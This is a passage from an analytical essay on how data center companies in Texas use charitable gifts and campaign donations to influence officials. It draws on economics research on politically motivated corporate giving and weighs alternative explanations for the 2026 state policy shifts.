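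### Charity as a way to influence officials

A gift that does not change residents' opinions can still benefit a company if it changes how officials treat the company. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi studied this by matching grants from large American companies' charitable foundations with the districts and committee seats of members of Congress.

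When a representative joined a committee that mattered to a company, that company's foundation tended to give more to charities in the representative's district. The company's political action committee, which gives to campaigns, followed a similar pattern. Charities with a politician on the board were also much more likely to receive grants. The economists estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees spent.

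The 6.3% should not be applied to the $343 million in Texas, because Bertrand and her colleagues studied foundations that give all over the country for many reasons, and looked for the portion that followed political power. Data center companies give mostly where they are building, so business reasons probably account for far more than 6.3% of their giving. The study also covered Congress, whose members need donations and publicity more than the commissioners of a small county do. It does establish that companies use charity for influence often enough for economists to detect it in the records, even though the motive for a single gift is rarely clear.

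*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a second paper by Bertrand and co-authors, examined what nonprofits did after they received the money. Companies and nonprofits can both submit comments when a federal agency proposes a rule. A nonprofit that had recently received a grant was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, and its comments were more similar to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. Regulators may mistake such comments for independent support.

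Something similar could happen in a small town without anyone asking for it. If a company has paid for the museum, the clinic and the school's science center, the people who run them may be reluctant to criticize it at a public meeting, and commissioners often listen to them. The company could gain from their silence even if a poll showed no change in residents' views. But support for a project does not prove that a gift bought that support, and Huff endorsed a project without asking for a donation.

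### Campaign money and the state's change of course

Donors connected to data centers also gave directly to politicians. In *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026) counted $9 million in donations to Abbott alone, a little over half of it from the industry itself. According to the San Antonio Current, the real estate investor Ed Roski Jr. gave Abbott $1 million in April 2026 and the energy executive Kelcy Warren gave him $500,000 in June, and both men's companies had recently announced deals related to data centers. Rhett Bennett of Black Mountain, an energy company building data centers across Texas, also gave $500,000.

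Abbott did not depend on this money. He began 2026 with $105 million in his campaign fund, according to E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (2026), so the $9 million was less than a tenth of what he already had. Some donors also had other interests in state policy. Warren's pipeline company, for example, would have reasons to support a Texas governor even without data centers.

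Abbott became much tougher on the industry while donors connected to it were giving to his campaign. He called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods in June, then paused new grid connections in August and environmental permits in September. In late August he said data center companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win community support, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026).

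Sid Miller, the agriculture commissioner, dismissed one of Abbott's announcements as "a dog and pony show" meant to reduce pressure on him before the election. Soon after the permit order, Public Citizen said that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had not stopped issuing data center permits, while the agency said it was complying with the order, according to Koski. The agency then shut down its online permit filing system after watchdog groups raised concerns.

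This sequence fits several explanations equally well. The donations may have had no influence on Abbott's decisions, or they may have won the industry an audit instead of a permanent ban. Donors may also have given more because they expected tougher rules. The effect of the gifts to towns is also uncertain, because nobody knows what Abbott would have done if the companies had given nothing, though a gift like the water tower in Turkey, Texas, was unlikely to change state policy.

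Supporters of data centers also gave money to both sides of the U.S. Senate race. The data center industry gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the political operation of Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, while he was running for the Senate, according to NOTUS's *Ken Paxton’s Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations*. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wanted stricter regulation and a dividend that would give Americans part of the profits from data centers. KERA News' *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who has spoken in favor of data centers, gave $10 million to a group supporting Talarico. Hoffman has long been a major Democratic donor, so the gift may have had nothing to do with data centers.

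Election results are a poor measure of what rural voters think of the companies. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Data centers are driving some conservative Texas voters away from the GOP*, spoke to a handful of conservatives in Hood County who planned to vote for Democrats or stay home because of data centers. Republicans lost ground in rural Texas in November, according to The Texas Tribune's *Graphics and data reporting*, and Talarico did especially well in the Panhandle, which includes the town of Turkey. But in August, 61% of rural voters backed Abbott, up from 55% in June, and 60% opposed a data center in their community, so at least a fifth must have both backed Abbott and opposed a data center.

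Most voters also had other priorities. In the Texas Politics Project's August *Texas Statewide Survey* (2026), 19% chose inflation as the most important problem facing the state, 3% chose energy or the grid, and 2% each chose the water supply and utility rates. Rural voters who abandoned the Republicans in November could have done so because of inflation.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, wants to go further than he did. Within days of the election, she called for a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature meets in January 2027 and can pass "real protections". Her agenda also includes community input, union labor requirements and an end to the industry's tax subsidies, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026). She will not take office until after the session begins, so only Abbott could order the moratorium. Once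 she is governor, she could support a law that lets counties refuse data centers. Companies would then need the consent of places like Hood County, and their commissioners' votes would be a better test of what the gifts had achieved than any poll so far.
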